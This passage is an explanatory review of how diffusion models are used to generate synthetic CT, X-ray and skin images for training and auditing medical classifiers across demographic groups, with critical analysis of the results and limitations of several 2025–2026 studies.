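The number a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step t rises, so the scan gradually disappears. A network receives the noisy image, the step number and a description such as the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. It learns to predict the noise by minimising

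loss = |ε − predicted noise|²

To make a new scan, the computer starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise that the network predicts, often in 75 to 100 steps. To make the result follow the description more closely, the computer predicts the noise both with the description (N_text) and without it (N_none), then exaggerates the difference:

noise to remove = N_none + s × (N_text − N_none)

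A common value for s is about 7. A developer can request 2,000 scans of women over 80 with a disease from the generator, even if the training data has very few. The requested diagnosis becomes each scan's label, which is correct only if the generator followed the request.

### Synthetic COVID-19 scans for training

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested this on chest CT scans, which consist of many cross-sectional images called slices, in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. Their classifier had to tell COVID-19 from normal lungs. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, to make 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of two sexes, five age bands and two diagnoses.

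They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts of right and wrong predictions:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A value of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 means the predictions are no better than chance, and −1 means every prediction is wrong. The classifier that caught 40 of 50 ill patients and wrongly flagged 95 of 950 healthy ones would score 0.45.

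| Training data | Average MCC of the ten groups | Worst-group MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A class-balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.52 |

Pretraining on synthetic slices and then training on 1% of the real data gave the best worst-group result of all 22 training schemes. When 500 real slices were mixed with synthetic ones in a single training set, the synthetic slices outnumbered them 80 to 1, so the real slices had little influence. In the two-stage scheme, the network finished training on real slices alone, with a smaller learning rate.

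Pretraining on synthetic slices that copied the real mix of patients gave an average MCC about 0.12 lower than pretraining on the balanced synthetic set, and also lower than training only on real data. But the balanced set had equal numbers of ill and healthy patients as well as equal numbers from each group, so the experiment cannot show how much each kind of balance contributed.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the result as a hundredfold reduction in real data, but they don't count the 62,829 real slices, from 644 patients, on which they trained the generator. With the 585 slices used afterwards, the total is 63,414, more than the 58,499 used for the ordinary network. A hospital with only a few hundred scans could not repeat this without a generator that someone else had trained on many more.

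The test is also questionable because, according to the paper, the same real slices served as both the generator's training data and the held-back test set. If so, the synthetic slices could have given the classifier information about the test patients that the network trained only on real data did not have.

The experiment also does not support the researchers' claim that adding synthetic slices to 500 real ones did harm. They compared a network trained on the mixture with one trained on all 58,499 real slices, but not with one trained on the 500 alone. The evidence for the two-stage schedule is stronger, because both versions used the same synthetic slices and almost the same number of real ones, but all the results come from one dataset and one generator.

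### Synthetic patients for an audit

A small group often has too few test cases for a precise audit, so Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic slices to test classifiers trained on real ones. They treated results on 71,037 real slices as the truth, then checked whether results on a synthetic set of the same size or on a separate real set of 16,761 slices came closer.

Seven of the ten groups had enough data for their rankings to be compared. These groups ranked in the same order on the synthetic set as on the large real set, both by MCC and by sensitivity. For MCC, the rank correlation with the large real set was 1.00 for the synthetic set and 0.61 for the small real set. In groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the average error in MCC was 0.08 for the synthetic set and 0.18 for the small real set. In larger groups, the synthetic set had the larger error, at 0.18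 compared with 0.07.

This test has an overlap problem too, because the generator had been trained on about 72% of the real slices from which the researchers drew both real test sets. The synthetic set may therefore have matched the "truth" better than it would match new patients.

The generator did not reliably produce the requested age, either. A separate network that sorted the synthetic slices into five age bands matched the requested band only 33% to 37% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. For sex, the match was 84% to 85%. Some of the age mismatch may come from errors in the sorting network, since age is hard to read from a single slice. But if many slices generated to represent women under 20 look like those of older patients, testing on them reveals little about performance on young women.

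Like precision, MCC depends on how common the disease is. A classifier with 98% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate has an MCC of 0.96 in a group where half the patients are ill, but 0.69 where 2% are. The researchers gave each synthetic group the same share of COVID-19 cases as the real one. That alone could reproduce much of the ranking, even if the synthetic slices did not resemble those of the real patients in each group. It would not explain why the order for sensitivity also matched.

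The same team ran a cleaner test on chest X-rays in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), using 28,174 real images held out from all training as the reference. For the nine rarest combinations of age, sex and race, a small real test set had only 6 to 47 images per combination, and its AUROC estimates were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.023 for synthetic images. For the nine most common combinations, real images gave more accurate estimates, with an error of 0.010 against 0.038.

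For Asian women aged 60 to 80, for example, 51 real images gave an AUROC of 0.88, while the synthetic images and the reference set both gave 0.78. This is good evidence that synthetic patients can help when real ones are very scarce, though it comes from a single classifier. The confidence intervals for synthetic sets account only for the number of images, so they leave out possible errors in how the generated images represent the group.

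### Other generators

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) tests synthetic pretraining more fairly, because its generator and classifiers learned from the same real X-rays. The generator produced 565,154 synthetic images from a Boston hospital's data. On new patients from that hospital, AUROC was 0.772 with real images alone, 0.770 with synthetic images mixed in and 0.798 with pretraining on synthetic images. Pretraining also scored highest on three of four outside collections and tied with mixing for the highest score on the fourth, CheXpert.

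The effect on fairness was less consistent. At the Boston hospital, the gap in AUROC between groups defined by sex and race was 0.149 with and without synthetic pretraining. On CheXpert it fell from 0.051 to 0.038. But on PadChest, the gap between groups defined by sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315. Gaps in the rate of missed disease shrank by 19% on average.

Mixing real and synthetic images can work when the synthetic ones do not greatly outnumber the real ones. *CIPHER* (2026) generally used one synthetic image for each real one and reports smaller gaps between groups on both chest X-rays and skin images. In the CT study, an equal mixture also raised worst-group MCC from 0.17 to 0.31.

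The quality of the generator also matters. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,150 skin images, about 11% of which showed dark skin. Its method shows the generator rare combinations of group and disease more often and adds a term to keep different classes distinct. Doctors also choose which of two images better shows the disease, and training moves the generator towards their choices.

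| Training data for the skin classifier | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| With images from ordinary Stable Diffusion | 25.0 | 8.2 |
| With images from FairGen | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Images from the ordinary generator made both gaps larger. FairGen made them much smaller, but it also gives more weight to groups with low accuracy while training the classifier, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. On chest X-rays, the ordinary generator narrowed the sensitivity gap from 0.61 to 0.43, slightly more than FairGen, which narrowed it to 0.49.

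In a blinded check, an expert looked at pairs of images, one real and one generated by FairGen, and chose the one that better showed the disease. The expert chose the generated image in 85% of skin pairs, 55% of X-ray pairs and 25% of brain pairs. There were only 20 pairs of each kind, so the X-ray result represents 11 choices.

### Can a generator supply what it never saw?

Suppose a dataset has 20 ill patients from a group, and the disease takes an unusual form in 5% of that group's cases. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 has this form. A generator trained on them could make thousands of new scans without showing it, unless it was also trained on other patients who had the form. Li and colleagues give the real example of psoriasis, which often looks greyish or violet on dark skin instead of salmon pink. A generator trained only on images of psoriasis on light skin may produce pink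 patches on darker skin.

Image generators can combine patient attributes they have learned separately. In the CompDiff study, Ibrahim and colleagues removed 16 combinations of age, sex and race from the training data. The remaining data might include Asian patients, men and people over 80, for instance, but no Asian men over 80. For all 16 combinations, the study's generator produced images that were statistically closer to real scans than those of two other generators. Two radiologists rated the realism of its images at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for real scans.

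This shows that a generator can fill gaps between groups in its training data, but not that it can produce signs of disease that occur only in the missing group. The researchers also used real scans from the missing combinations to choose which version of each generator to test, so those combinations were not completely unseen.

Some of the variation in successful studies came from additional real data. Ktena and colleagues tested synthetic skin photographs when one sex had at most 100 training examples. Sensitivity for dangerous conditions rose by 27% of its original value on similar patients and by 64% on an Australian population, but the generator had also been trained on unlabelled photographs of that Australian population. In their X-ray experiment, the generator was trained on no images from the outside test hospital, and the gap between men and women there still fell by 45%. Extra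 real images are therefore not always necessary, but unlabelled photographs are an easy source of variation where hospitals have them. Doctors' choices between images, as in FairGen, can also add knowledge that the dataset lacks.

Generators can also be least reliable for the groups with the least real data. Moroianu and colleagues had 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients, their smallest group. They requested equal numbers of synthetic images for each of four racial groups and kept those that a separate classifier assigned to the requested group. About 156,000 images passed for each of the other groups, but only 97,903 passed for Asian patients. Even an image that passes may show only the features that the classifier associates with the group.

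Ktena and colleagues recommend synthetic data only as a complement to further data collection, with rigorous testing on real patients. For a small group, developers could keep some real patients out of the generator's training data, then check whether a classifier trained with the synthetic images detects disease in those patients more often than one trained without the images.
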